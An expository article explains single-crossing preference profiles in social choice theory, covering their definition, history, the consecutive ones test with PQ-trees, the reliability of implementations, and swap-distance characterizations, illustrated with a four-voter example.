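# Single-Crossing Preference Profiles and the Consecutive Ones Test

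## What is a single-crossing preference profile?

A preference profile, which is a collection of voters' rankings of the same alternatives, is single-crossing if the voters can be lined up so that, for every two alternatives, those who prefer one all stand to one side of those who prefer the other. Along the line, the preference between the two alternatives then changes at most once. The property belongs to social choice theory, which studies how a group turns its members' preferences into a decision. Economists have assumed it since the 1970s in models where people differ in one characteristic, such as income, and computer scientists later worked out how to check whether a profile has it.

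### Rankings, majorities and cycles

A ranking here orders a finite set of alternatives from first to last, without ties. For example, cab ranks c first, a second and b last. A preference profile lists one ranking for each voter, so a ranking held by two voters appears twice. There are n voters and m alternatives.

The majority relation of a profile compares the alternatives two at a time. Alternative a beats b if more voters rank a above b than b above a, and the two tie if the numbers are equal. For example, if four voters have the rankings cab, bca, bac and cba, then b and c each beat a by three votes to one, and b and c tie with two votes each.

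In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet observed that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Three voters are enough to show this, with the rankings abc, bca and cab. The voters with abc and cab prefer a to b, those with abc and bca prefer b to c, and those with bca and cab prefer c to a. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same other alternative.

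Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem, because Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that difficulties arise in some form under every rule that is not a dictatorship, as Demange (2011) recalls in *Majority relation and median representative ordering*. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, with three or more alternatives, a voter can sometimes benefit from misreporting a ranking under any non-dictatorial rule. But these theorems assume that voters may hold any rankings, and that assumption is open to challenge. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, cite several empirical studies which suggest that cycles are rare in real elections. This raises the question of what kind of order among voters' preferences would prevent cycles.

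Duncan Black's single-peakedness (1948) is the best-known condition that rules out majority cycles. It places the alternatives on a line and requires each voter to like them less the further they lie from the voter's favourite in either direction. *Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List, 2007) distinguishes this from conditions that place the voters on a line instead, such as single-crossing. Single-crossing also rules out cycles because, when the number of voters is odd, the middle voter on the line agrees with the majority on every pair of alternatives.

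Saporiti and Tohmé, in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, stress that the two restrictions differ in kind. Single-peakedness limits the shape of each voter's ranking, while single-crossing limits how voters may differ from one another, and any individual ranking can occur in a single-crossing profile. They also think that people are often easier to order than alternatives are. In redistribution, for example, the ways to divide a country's wealth have no obvious order, but its citizens do, from poor to rich.

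### The exact condition

A voter order is an arrangement of the voters in a line, and an interval of it is a set of voters who stand next to one another with nobody else in between. The empty set counts as an interval. With these words the definition that Elkind and colleagues use is short:

A profile is single-crossing if its voters can be ordered so that, for every two alternatives a and b, the voters who prefer a to b form an interval, and so do the voters who prefer b to a.

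Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger, in *A characterization of the single-crossing domain*, equivalently require that, for every two alternatives a and b, the line can be cut into an initial piece and a final piece so that everyone in one piece prefers a and everyone in the other prefers b. Either piece may be empty.

The two versions are equivalent. Rankings have no ties, so every voter belongs to exactly one of the two groups. Suppose both groups are intervals and neither is empty. The first voter in the line belongs to one of them, say the supporters of a. An interval that contains the first position consists of the first k positions for some k, so the supporters of a form an initial segment and the supporters of b form the remaining final segment. If one group is empty, the other is the whole line. Conversely, an initial segment and the remaining final segment are both intervals. Each pair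 of alternatives therefore has a single cut point, somewhere between position 0 and position n.

The definition has to mention both groups. If four voters, in order along the line, prefer c, b, b and c when choosing between b and c, the supporters of b form one interval, but the two supporters of c stand at opposite ends, so support switches twice. This is why the table of zeros and ones used to test the property treats (a, b) and (b, a) as separate pairs.

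*Strategy-proofness and single-crossing* (Saporiti, 2009) formulates the condition in terms of betweenness, requiring that whenever two voters rank x above y, every voter between them does too. This is equivalent to the interval condition, since a set is an interval exactly when it contains everyone between any two of its members.

Many economics texts, including Saporiti's, define single-crossing with two lines, one for the voters and one for the alternatives. If y lies to the right of x and some voter prefers y to x, then every voter further to the right must too. This is equivalent to the definition above, because any voter order that satisfies that definition also gives a suitable line of alternatives, namely the first voter's ranking, with the best on the left and the worst on the right. If y lies to the right of x on this line, the first voter prefers x, so any voter who prefers y comes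 after the cut point for that pair, and every voter further to the right also prefers y. Osborne (2025) sets the equivalence as an exercise in *Models in Political Economy*. The profile need not be single-peaked on this line of alternatives.

### A profile with four voters

The four rankings from before make a good test case. Bredereck and colleagues use the same profile, with numbers in place of letters:

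- V1: cab
- V2: bca
- V3: bac
- V4: cba

The profile is not single-crossing in the listed order. On the pair {b, c}, V1 prefers c, V2 and V3 prefer b, and V4 prefers c, so support switches twice. The pair {a, c} also fails, because only V3 prefers a, and voters on both sides of V3 prefer c. Only {a, b} meets the condition, with V1 preferring a and the other three preferring b.

Now move V4 to the second place, so that the line reads V1, V4, V2, V3.

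- On {a, b}, V1 prefers a, and V4, V2 and V3 prefer b. The switch comes after the first voter.
- On {b, c}, V1 and V4 prefer c, and V2 and V3 prefer b. The switch comes after the second voter.
- On {a, c}, V1, V4 and V2 prefer c, and V3 prefers a. The switch comes after the third voter.

Every pair switches exactly once, so the profile is single-crossing. All three pairs had to switch because V1 and V3 are at the two ends and their rankings are reversals of each other.

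Elkind and colleagues describe a picture that makes the name of the property clear. Write each ranking as a column, best alternative on top, and set the columns side by side in the voter order:

| | V1 | V4 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | c | c | b | b |
| second | a | b | c | a |
| third | b | a | a | c |

The cells where each alternative appears then form a path across the columns. The path of c goes from top to bottom, and the path of b goes from bottom to top. The path of a drops from second place to third and comes back up. The paths of a and b cross between V1 and V4, those of b and c between V4 and V2, and those of a and c between V2 and V3, so each pair crosses only once. A path may bend any number of times, as a's does here, because the definition restricts only how often two paths cross. With the columns in the listed order, the path of c crosses each of the others twice.

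### Some order must exist

As the example shows, a profile that fails in one order may pass in another, and it counts as single-crossing if any order works. Osborne's definition likewise requires the condition to hold "for some linear order" of the individuals. Saying that a profile is not single-crossing is a stronger claim, because it means that all n! possible orders fail.

For four voters there are 24 orders, and a little reasoning disposes of most of them. V1 is the only voter who prefers a to b, so V1 must stand at an end of the line; anywhere else, supporters of b would stand on both sides. V3 is the only voter who prefers a to c and must stand at an end for the same reason. That leaves V2 and V4 for the middle, and since V4 sides with V1 over b and c, V4 must stand next to V1. Only the order V1, V4, V2, V3 and its mirror image survive. (The mirror image of a good order is always good,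 because reversing the line turns initial segments into final ones.)

The condition is restrictive because the same ordering of the voters must work for every pair of alternatives, though the cut point may differ from pair to pair. For any single pair, one can put the supporters of a on the left and the supporters of b on the right, so every profile with two alternatives is single-crossing. So is every profile with two voters. The smallest profiles that fail have three voters and three alternatives, and Condorcet's three rankings, abc, bca and cab, are an example. Only the voter with bca prefers b to a, only the voter with cab prefers c to b, and only the voter with abc prefers a to c. Whichever voter is in the middle therefore disagrees with the voters on both sides about one of the pairs, so no ordering satisfies the condition.

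A single-crossing profile remains single-crossing when voters or alternatives are deleted, with the remaining voters in the same order. If some voters are removed, those left from an initial segment of the old order form an initial segment of the new one. If some alternatives are removed, the pairs that contained them disappear, and the voters compare the remaining alternatives as before. Bredereck and colleagues state this as a lemma, and Elkind and colleagues call properties of this kind hereditary.

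Not every attractive property of profiles is hereditary. Elkind and colleagues give the example of four voters with the rankings abc, abc, bca and cab. Here a beats b by three to one and ties with c, so no alternative beats a. Deleting one of the two abc voters leaves the Condorcet cycle, in which every alternative loses to another.

Adding a voter can destroy the single-crossing property. If a fifth voter with the ranking abc joins V1 to V4, the enlarged profile contains abc, bca (from V2) and cab (from V1), which are Condorcet's three rankings. If the five voters had a good order, deleting the other two would leave a good order of these three, but none exists. By the same argument, three such voters are enough to spoil the property in a profile of a million. Finding them therefore proves that a profile is not single-crossing, but it also means that large elections are less likely to satisfy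 the condition exactly.

### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of the economics of taxation. James Mirrlees's 1971 theory of income taxes and Kevin Roberts's 1977 analysis of voting over tax schedules both consider people who differ in earning power. In this setting, it is natural to assume that if a voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, poorer voters do too. Roberts called his condition hierarchical adherence.

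Grandmont (1978), in *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule*, used betweenness, a notion that John Kemeny and Laurie Snell brought into social choice in 1962. One ranking lies between two others if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. Grandmont assigned each person a characteristic, which could vary in several dimensions, and assumed that people with intermediate characteristics have intermediate preferences. Demange sees a weakness in his result on majority voting, because it requires a characteristic that is a median in every direction, and in several dimensions such a point typically does not exist. On a line, a median person always exists when the number of people is odd.

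The closest ancestor of the definition above is Paul Rothstein's order restriction, from 1990 and 1991. It requires that the voters can be lined up so that, for every two alternatives, those who prefer one all stand to one side of those who prefer the other. Some authors treat single-crossing as narrower than this, and Dietrich and List call it a special case. The disagreement is mostly about whether the order of the voters is fixed in advance. Saporiti and Tohmé assume that voters already have numbered types, and call a profile single-crossing only if it crosses once in that numbering. In their example, the rankings are xzy, xyz and zyx, in this order. The preferred alternative between y and z is z, then y, then z, so the profile is not single-crossing in their sense. It still satisfies order restriction, because swapping the first two voters removes the extra crossing. If the types can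 be renumbered, the two conditions are equivalent, and writers on computation generally use "single-crossing" in this more permissive sense.

Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that several conditions from the earlier literature, including assumptions about how steeply people's indifference curves slope, either imply or are equivalent to one single-crossing condition that refers only to how people order the alternatives. They recommended this condition as easy to check in applications and used it in models of redistributive taxation and trade union bargaining. In such models, voters are ordered by income or ability. Ballots alone don't give such an order, and Bredereck and colleagues turn the search for one into a question about a table of zeros and ones.

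## How does the consecutive ones test work?

The voter-by-pair matrix of a profile has one row for each voter and one column for each ordered pair of alternatives. The entry in row V and column (a, b) is 1 if V prefers a to b, and 0 if V prefers b to a. With n voters and m alternatives, the matrix has n rows and m(m − 1) columns. A matrix of zeros and ones has the consecutive ones property if its rows can be reordered so that the ones in every column are consecutive. Only whole rows can move, so a reordering that makes the ones consecutive in one column can separate them in another.

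Bredereck and colleagues showed that a profile is single-crossing exactly when its voter-by-pair matrix has the consecutive ones property. Fast algorithms for testing it had existed since the 1970s, so the result gave a fast test for single-crossing profiles.

### From rankings to zeros and ones

The profile with V1 (cab), V2 (bca), V3 (bac) and V4 (cba) has four voters and three alternatives, which makes four rows and six columns. V1 ranks a above b, so V1's row has a 1 under (a, b) and a 0 under (b, a). V1 also ranks c above both a and b, so the row has a 1 under (c, a) and (c, b) and a 0 under (a, c) and (b, c). The other rows follow in the same way:

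| | (a, b) | (b, a) | (a, c) | (c, a) | (b, c) | (c, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| V2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| V3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| V4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two columns fail in this order. Column (c, a) reads 1, 1, 0, 1 from top to bottom, and column (c, b) reads 1, 0, 0, 1. Moving V4 to the second place repairs both:

| | (a, b) | (b, a) | (a, c) | (c, a) | (b, c) | (c, b) |
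|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| V4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| V2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| V3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Now the ones in every column form a single block, so the matrix has the consecutive ones property. The order V1, V4, V2, V3 is also the one that makes the profile single-crossing, and the lemma explains why:

**Lemma (Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger).** A profile is single-crossing if and only if its voter-by-pair matrix has the consecutive ones property.

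*Proof.* An order of the rows is the same thing as an order of the voters, so fix one. The ones in column (a, b) stand in the rows of the voters who prefer a to b, and they are consecutive exactly when those voters form an interval. The ones in column (b, a) are consecutive exactly when the voters who prefer b to a form an interval. All columns therefore pass in this order if and only if, for every two alternatives, both groups of voters are intervals, which is the definition of a single-crossing order. So an order that suits the matrix exists if and only if an order that suits the profile exists. ∎

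The proof matches the orders one to one, so an algorithm that finds every row order with consecutive ones in each column also finds every single-crossing voter order. The proof never uses the fact that each voter's preferences form a ranking, so it also works for voters whose pairwise preferences are inconsistent, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a.

### Why each pair needs two columns

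The test needs both column (a, b) and column (b, a), which is the same column with zeros and ones exchanged, because the voters marked 1 can form an interval when the voters marked 0 do not. In the listed order V1, V2, V3, V4, the columns (a, b), (a, c) and (b, c) are 1000, 0010 and 0110. The ones are consecutive in all three, so a test that used only these columns would accept this order, even though it is not single-crossing.

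Here the error concerns only the order, since the profile is single-crossing anyway. With Condorcet's three rankings, half of the columns give the wrong answer about the profile itself:

| | (a, c) | (b, a) | (c, b) | (c, a) | (a, b) | (b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| bca | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cab | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The columns (a, c), (b, a) and (c, b) form a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and each column. A single 1 is always consecutive, so these columns pass in all six row orders. The columns (c, a), (a, b) and (b, c) each have a single 0, and each in a different row, so whichever voter's row is in the middle, one of these columns has its 0 between two 1s and fails.

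Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) met the same difficulty in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. They want to order the issues in a table of voters' yes-or-no opinions so that each voter's approvals come all at the start or all at the end. The usual remedy is to append a copy of the table with all entries negated, which forces the disapprovals to be consecutive as well. A voter-by-pair matrix already contains its own negated copy, so it doesn't need this step. Allowing support to switch twice on a pair gives a weaker condition, called two-crossing.

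### The first test came from genetics

Fulkerson and Gross introduced the consecutive ones property in *Incidence Matrices and Interval Graphs*, a 1964 RAND Corporation memorandum that a journal published in 1965. Their first example of a matrix without the property consists of the same three columns that fail for Condorcet's rankings, in the order (c, a), (a, b), (b, c). They were working on a question from genetics. Experiments could determine whether the altered stretches of two mutant genes overlapped, and biologists wanted to know whether the results were consistent with a gene whose elements lie in a line. One data set, covering 145 mutants of a virus, was consistent with a line. Fulkerson and Gross showed that the biologists' question is a special case of asking whether the rows of a 0-1 matrix can be ordered so that the ones in each column are consecutive.

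They first asked how much one needs to know about a matrix to decide this. Knowing which columns share a 1 is not enough. Every two columns share a 1 in the failing matrix, but also in a matrix with one row of ones and two rows of zeros, which passes. It is enough to know how many 1s each column has and in how many rows each two columns both have a 1. For a profile, these are the numbers of voters who prefer a to b and also c to d, for all choices of the two pairs. Two profiles with the same numbers are either both single-crossing or both not. If they are single-crossing, they contain the same rankings the same number of times.

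Their test uses these counts to place the columns. Two columns overlap if they share a 1 and each has a 1 where the other has a 0. In the four-voter example, (b, a) and (c, a) both have three ones and share two, so they overlap.

1. Put the ones of (b, a) in positions 2 to 4. Those of (c, a) must then go in positions 1 to 3, or in positions 3 to 5, which gives the mirror image.
2. Column (c, b) has two ones. It shares one with (b, a) and both with (c, a), so it must occupy positions 1 and 2.
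3. Column (b, c) shares both of its ones with (b, a) and one with (c, a), so it must occupy positions 3 and 4.

Among these four columns, position 1 now has ones only under (c, a) and (c, b), which matches V1's pattern. Positions 2, 3 and 4 likewise match V4, V2 and V3. The columns (a, b) and (a, c) each have a single 1, so they satisfy the consecutive ones condition in any row order.

Fulkerson and Gross proved that when the columns fall into several groups with no overlaps between groups, the matrix has the property if and only if each group has it. The drawback of their method is that it needs many comparisons. With 10 alternatives there are 90 columns and 4,005 pairs, and each comparison runs through all n voters. The number of pairs grows roughly with the fourth power of m.

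### PQ-trees

Kellogg Booth and George Lueker found a way to process one column at a time without comparing it with the others. Their 1975 paper, *Linear Algorithms to Recognize Interval Graphs*, introduced the PQ-tree, a data structure that represents every row order that is still possible. Their fuller 1976 account, *Testing for the consecutive ones property, interval graphs, and graph planarity*, became the standard reference.

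In a profile's PQ-tree, the leaves are the voters. Every other node is either a P-node, whose children can appear in any order, or a Q-node, whose children's order can only be reversed. Reading the leaves from left to right gives one voter order, and the tree represents all the orders that result from rearranging children in these ways.

Booth (1975) writes PQ-trees as formulas in his doctoral thesis, *PQ-Tree Algorithms*, with round brackets for P-nodes and square brackets for Q-nodes. For example, (V1 V2 V3 V4) allows all 24 orders of four voters, and [V1 V4 V2 V3] allows only that order and its reverse. The tree [V1 (V2 V4) V3] lets V2 and V4 swap places between V1 and V3, and also allows the reverse of each order. To count the orders a tree allows, Booth multiplies together 2 for each Q-node and k! for each P-node with k children, which gives 2 × 2! = 4 for the last tree. A Q-node needs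 at least three children, because reversing two children is the same as reordering them.

The test starts with a single P-node above all the voters, which rules nothing out. For each column it takes the set S of voters with a 1 and changes the tree so that exactly those orders remain in which S is consecutive. If no such order remains, the matrix lacks the property and the test stops. The four-voter profile gives this run:

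| Column | Voters with a 1 | Tree afterwards | Orders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | (V1 V2 V3 V4) | 24 |
| (a, b) | V1 | (V1 V2 V3 V4) | 24 |
| (b, a) | V2, V3, V4 | (V1 (V2 V3 V4)) | 12 |
| (a, c) | V3 | (V1 (V2 V3 V4)) | 12 |
| (c, a) | V1, V2, V4 | [V1 (V2 V4) V3] | 4 |
| (b, c) | V2, V3 | [V1 V4 V2 V3] | 2 |
| (c, b) | V1, V4 | [V1 V4 V2 V3] | 2 |

The step for (c, a) shows how an update works. Booth and Lueker call a node full if all the leaves below it are in S, empty if none are, and partial if only some are. Before this step, the tree is (V1 (V2 V3 V4)) and S contains V1, V2 and V4. The leaf V1 is full, and the inner P-node is partial because V3 is not in S. For the voters in S to be consecutive, V2 and V4 must be next to each other, with V1 on one side of them and V3 on the other. The update puts V1, the group (V2 V4) and V3 under a Q-node, in that order, because a P-node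 would allow too many orders.

The next column, (b, c), requires V2 and V3 to be adjacent. This fixes the order of V2 and V4, so the group becomes part of the Q-node. The last column changes nothing, because V1 and V4 are already adjacent.

Booth and Lueker count the partial nodes that have no partial children. If a set S can form a block, there are at most two such nodes, because a block has only two ends. A set can also fail because a Q-node holds its members apart, as happens with Condorcet's rankings. Let W1, W2 and W3 be the voters with rankings abc, bca and cab. Column (a, b) has its ones at W1 and W3, which gives ((W1 W3) W2). Column (c, a) has its ones at W2 and W3, which gives [W1 W3 W2]. Column (b, c) then requires W1 and W2 to be neighbours, but they are at opposite ends of a Q-node, so the test fails.

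An update adds no orders, removes every order in which S is not consecutive, and keeps every order in which S is consecutive. The final tree therefore represents exactly the orders in which the ones in every column are consecutive. By the lemma, these are all the single-crossing orders of the voters. Booth and Lueker proved these three properties of updates for the matrices that arise from interval graphs, where they could process the columns in a convenient sequence, and sketched the extension to arbitrary matrices.

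The test gives a yes or no result, and a small change in one ballot can reverse it. Suppose V1 swaps its top two alternatives and votes acb instead of cab. Only two entries of the matrix change, in row V1 under (a, c) and (c, a). Column (a, c) now has its ones at V1 and V3, which gives the tree [V1 V3 (V2 V4)]. Column (b, c) turns this into [V1 V3 V2 V4]. Column (c, b) then requires V1 and V4 to be neighbours, but they are at opposite ends, so the test fails. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) describes the same brittleness for 0-1 matrices, where a single corrupted entry can destroy the property. People who apply the idea to noisy data, such as archaeologists ordering finds by age, therefore usually rely on approximate methods.

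### What the final tree looks like

If all the rankings in a single-crossing profile differ, only one voter order and its reverse are single-crossing. The final tree is then a single Q-node with the voters as its children, like [V1 V4 V2 V3]. With two voters, the tree is instead a P-node with two children, which also represents an order and its reverse.

Voters with identical rankings have identical rows, so swapping them leaves the matrix unchanged. They must also be adjacent in any order that makes the ones consecutive. If a voter z with a different ranking stood between two identical voters, z would disagree with both on some pair {a, b}, and one of the columns (a, b) and (b, a) would have a 0 for z and a 1 for each of the identical voters. Fulkerson and Gross noted that equal rows can be brought together in any matrix with the consecutive ones property, but in a voter-by-pair matrix they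 must be together, because the negation of every column is also a column.

In the final tree, each group of two or more voters with identical rankings therefore hangs from its own P-node. If a fifth voter V5 joins the example with V2's ranking, bca, the tree becomes [V1 V4 (V2 V5) V3] and has four orders. If the profile has at least two different rankings, the number of good orders is 2 × k₁! × k₂! × ⋯, where k₁, k₂ and so on are the numbers of voters who share each ranking. If each of the four rankings in the example had three supporters, 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 of the 479,001,600 possible orders would be good, and the tree would represent them all with twelve leaves, four P-nodes and one Q-node. If everyone has the same ranking, the tree stays as it was at the start and every order is good.

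### How long the test takes

The bound of Booth and Lueker, as Elkind and colleagues state it, is proportional to the number of rows plus the number of columns plus the number of ones. A voter-by-pair matrix has n rows and m(m − 1) columns. Each voter prefers one member of every unordered pair, so each row contains exactly m(m − 1)/2 ones. The total is

n + m(m − 1) + n·m(m − 1)/2,

and the last term dominates, so the test takes O(nm²) steps. This notation means that the number of steps grows no faster than a constant times nm². Building the matrix does not change the bound. For each voter, a program first notes the position of every alternative in the ranking, which takes m steps, and then fills in each entry by comparing two positions.

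The test takes time linear in the size of the matrix, measured as the number of rows plus columns plus ones. In the four-voter example this sum is 4 + 6 + 12 = 22. With 1,000 voters, it is 1,000 + 90 + 45,000 = 46,090 for 10 alternatives and about 5 million for 100 alternatives. In the last case, the voters' rankings contain only 100,000 entries, about a fiftieth of the number of ones in the matrix. Bredereck and colleagues ended their paper by asking for a more direct and efficient method.

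John Bartholdi and Michael Trick had already used the consecutive ones problem in 1986, with a different matrix, to test whether voters' preferences are single-peaked.

### Can one trust the software?

Baharav and colleagues warn that programs for the consecutive ones problem are complicated and "notoriously error-prone", and that most available ones fail on some edge cases. They cite a comparison by Fink, Pfretzschner and Rutter (2021), *Experimental Comparison of PC-Trees and PQ-Trees*.

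Fink and colleagues looked for every available implementation of PQ-trees and of PC-trees, a variant that represents circular orders instead of linear ones, and found thirteen by other programmers. To get test cases, they ran a PQ-tree algorithm that checks whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossing edges. At each step they saved the current tree and the set that had to become consecutive. This gave them almost 200,000 sets that could become consecutive, and they added 3,800 that could not, to catch programs that accept sets they should reject.

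Five of the thirteen never reached the full comparison. One PC-tree program was incomplete, and two others were too entangled with a larger program to extract. One PQ-tree program crashed or gave wrong results on almost all inputs. Another was extremely slow, and its own authors had stated that they could not provide a correct version. The remaining eight did as follows:

| Implementation | Failures in 203,630 test cases |
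|---|---|
| OGDF (a graph-drawing library) | 0 |
| Gregable | 0 |
| SageMath (a mathematics system) | 0 |
| JGraphEd | 11 |
| BiVoC | 71 |
| Reisle | 236 |
| Zanetti | 454 |
| GraphSet | 580 |

Only three of the thirteen handled every case, which supports the warning. The failures in the table are rare, though. Even GraphSet failed on fewer than three cases in a thousand, and BiVoC's figure comes after Fink and colleagues had fixed a bug that crashed it far more often. But each test case was a single update, while a consecutive ones test performs one update for every column, and a profile with 100 alternatives has 9,900 columns, so a rare error can become likely over the whole test. In Zanetti's program, for example, some updates left the data in an inconsistent state that caused errors only later. In a further experiment with long sequences of updates on much larger graphs, the program gave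 wrong results for nearly all graphs of one type.

A program can pass these tests and still have bugs. Gregable made no mistakes in them, but its author describes the code as buggy on some rare inputs. None of the test cases came from voting, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often these programs would misjudge a profile.

The errors are understandable. Booth and Lueker's published update procedure has nine templates, which a program must match against parts of the tree and apply repeatedly. To run in linear time, the program must also avoid touching parts of the tree that an update does not concern. For example, only the outermost children of a Q-node need a valid link to their parent in Booth and Lueker's design, because correcting every child's link at each merger would take too long.

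PC-trees need only one kind of update and can do everything PQ-trees can, but Fink and colleagues found several subtle mistakes in the published description of how to program them. They corrected these and wrote two PC-tree programs. Both passed all the tests. One ran about twice as fast as OGDF's program, and the other about four times as fast.

Much of this difficulty is avoidable for profiles. Exactly half of the entries in a voter-by-pair matrix are ones, so a program can walk through the whole tree for every column and still stay within the O(nm²) bound. A tree with n leaves has fewer than 2n nodes, so m(m − 1) walks take O(nm²) steps. SageMath's program worked this way after Fink and colleagues removed some unnecessary recursion. It was still 30 to 100 times slower than the other programs, perhaps partly because it is written in Python, but it made no errors.

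A positive answer is also easy to check by arranging the rows in the voter order the program returns and scanning each column once. A wrong negative answer is harder to notice, because a plain PQ-tree program returns nothing to inspect when it rejects a matrix. Meidanis, Porto and Telles (1998) extended PQ-trees to PQR-trees, which also indicate possible obstructions when the property fails. Zanetti's program implemented PQR-trees.

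## Can the voter order be found without the matrix?

Yes, a program can find the order by comparing whole rankings. The swap distance between two rankings, also called Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs of alternatives on which they disagree. For example, cab and bca agree on {a, c} and disagree on {a, b} and {b, c}, so their distance is 2. In a single-crossing profile, these distances behave like distances between points on a line, so a voter's distance from one end determines the voter's place in the order. Methods based on this need no PQ-tree and can also be faster, because a ranking has only m entries, while a voter's row in the matrix has m(m − 1).

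### Distances add up along the line

Swapping two neighbouring alternatives in a ranking changes the order of that pair only, so turning one ranking into another takes at least as many swaps as there are pairs on which they disagree. That many swaps are also enough, because as long as a ranking differs from the target, some two neighbouring alternatives are in the wrong order, and swapping them removes one disagreement. The swap distance is therefore the smallest number of neighbour swaps that turn one ranking into the other. For example, cab can be turned into bca in two swaps, first to cba and then to bca.

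With three alternatives, the six rankings form a hexagon whose corners, in order, are abc, acb, cab, cba, bca and bac. Neighbouring corners differ by one swap, and the distance between two rankings is the number of sides between them, counted the shorter way round. The four rankings in the running example, cab (V1), cba (V4), bca (V2) and bac (V3), are on four successive corners, which span half the hexagon. Condorcet's three rankings, abc, cab and bca, are on every other corner, so no half of the hexagon contains them all.

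For any three rankings u, v and w,

d(u, v) + d(v, w) = d(u, w) + 2k,

where k is the number of pairs on which u and w agree with each other but not with v. To see this, look at one pair of alternatives at a time. If all three rankings agree on it, it adds nothing to either side. If u and w agree but v differs, the pair adds 1 to each distance on the left and nothing to d(u, w), which accounts for the 2. If u and w disagree, v sides with exactly one of them, so the pair adds 1 to each side of the equation. The distances therefore add up exactly when k is 0, that is, when v agrees with u and w wherever they agree with each other. This is Kemeny's notion of betweenness.

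In a single-crossing order, every voter lies between any two voters who stand on either side. For any three voters in the order of the line, it follows that

d(first, third) = d(first, second) + d(second, third).

*Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) shows this by writing the distance between two voters on the line as the number of pairs whose cut point falls between them. Voters further apart on the line have more cut points between them. In the running example, one cut point lies between any two neighbouring voters, so V1 and V3, who are three steps apart, have distance 3.

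The converse holds too, and it gives a short test for a given order v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. The order is single-crossing if and only if

d(v₁, v₂) + d(v₂, v₃) + ⋯ + d(vₙ₋₁, vₙ) = d(v₁, vₙ).

The left side counts each pair of alternatives once for every time the preference between them switches along the line of voters. The right side counts the pair once if the number of switches is odd and not at all if it is even, so the two sides are equal exactly when no pair switches more than once. For the order V1, V4, V2, V3, the left side is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and d(V1, V3) is also 3. For the listed order V1, V2, V3, V4, the left side is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, but d(V1, V4) is only 1.

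A single-crossing order is therefore a shortest path of swaps from the first voter's ranking to the last voter's that passes through every other voter's ranking. Elkind and colleagues check the path by testing whether d(v₁, vᵢ) + d(vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁) = d(v₁, vᵢ₊₁) for every i. The check can stop at the first i for which the equation fails.

The voter-by-pair matrix contains the same distances. If two voters disagree about a and b, their rows differ in both column (a, b) and column (b, a), so the number of differing entries is exactly twice the swap distance. For example, V1's row is 1 0 0 1 0 1 and V2's row is 0 1 0 1 1 0. The rows differ in four places, so the swap distance between the two voters is 2.

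Additivity also saves work once the order is known, because the distance between any two voters is the difference between their distances from the first voter. For 1,000 voters, a program needs to compute only 999 distances and can get the rest of the 499,500 by subtraction. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* considers a clustering problem that requires all of these distances, and computing each separately would be the slowest part of its algorithm.

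### Why the order is unique

If a profile is single-crossing and all its rankings differ, its final PQ-tree allows only one voter order and its reverse. Elkind and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of voters, but a proof using distances is shorter.

*Proof.* With one or two voters there is nothing to show. Otherwise, take any three voters. In a single-crossing order, one of them stands between the other two, and the distance between the outer two is the sum of the other two distances. Both of those are positive because the rankings differ, so the outer two are the pair with the greatest distance. The rankings alone therefore determine who is in the middle, and all single-crossing orders agree on this for every three voters. Exactly two voters are never in the middle of any three, namely those at the ends, so all single-crossing orders have the same two ends. Choose one end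 and call it e. Of any two other voters x and y, the one in the middle of e, x and y must stand closer to e. This settles the whole order, and the only choice was which end to start from. ∎

Distances also limit how many different rankings can occur. Each time the ranking changes along the line, at least one pair of alternatives switches, and each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs switches at most once. A single-crossing profile therefore contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings, which is 4 for three alternatives, 11 for five and 46 for ten. Ten alternatives have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so an election with ten candidates and 47 different ballots can be ruled out without further testing. The number of voters has no limit, because any number of them can share a ranking.

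Elkind and colleagues describe a construction that reaches the bound for every m. Start with any ranking and move its top alternative down one place at a time until it is last. Then move the new top alternative down until it is second to last, and continue in the same way. With four alternatives this gives seven rankings:

abcd, bacd, bcad, bcda, cbda, cdba, dcba.

Alternative a takes three swaps to reach the bottom, b takes two to reach the place above it, and c takes one. With m alternatives, the number of swaps is (m − 1) + (m − 2) + ⋯ + 1 = m(m − 1)/2. No pair swaps twice, so the list is single-crossing.

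### The weak Bruhat order

In combinatorics, such lists are known as chains in the weak Bruhat order. This order is defined relative to a starting ranking, and it places a ranking u below a ranking v if v disagrees with the starting ranking on every pair on which u does. The starting ranking is at the bottom, and its reversal is at the top. Some rankings are not comparable. If the start is abc, for example, bac differs from it on {a, b} and acb on {b, c}, so neither is below the other. A chain is a set of rankings in which every two are comparable. A maximal chain, to which no further ranking can be added, runs from the starting ranking to its reversal by one neighbour swap at a time, so it contains m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings.

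The different rankings in a single-crossing profile form a chain starting from the first voter's ranking. Each ranking after the first keeps all the previous ranking's disagreements with the first voter and adds new ones. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (2026) gives this as a criterion: a set of rankings is single-crossing if and only if it contains one ranking such that the sets of disagreements with it are nested. Bredereck and colleagues point out that chains generate every single-crossing profile, up to renaming the alternatives.

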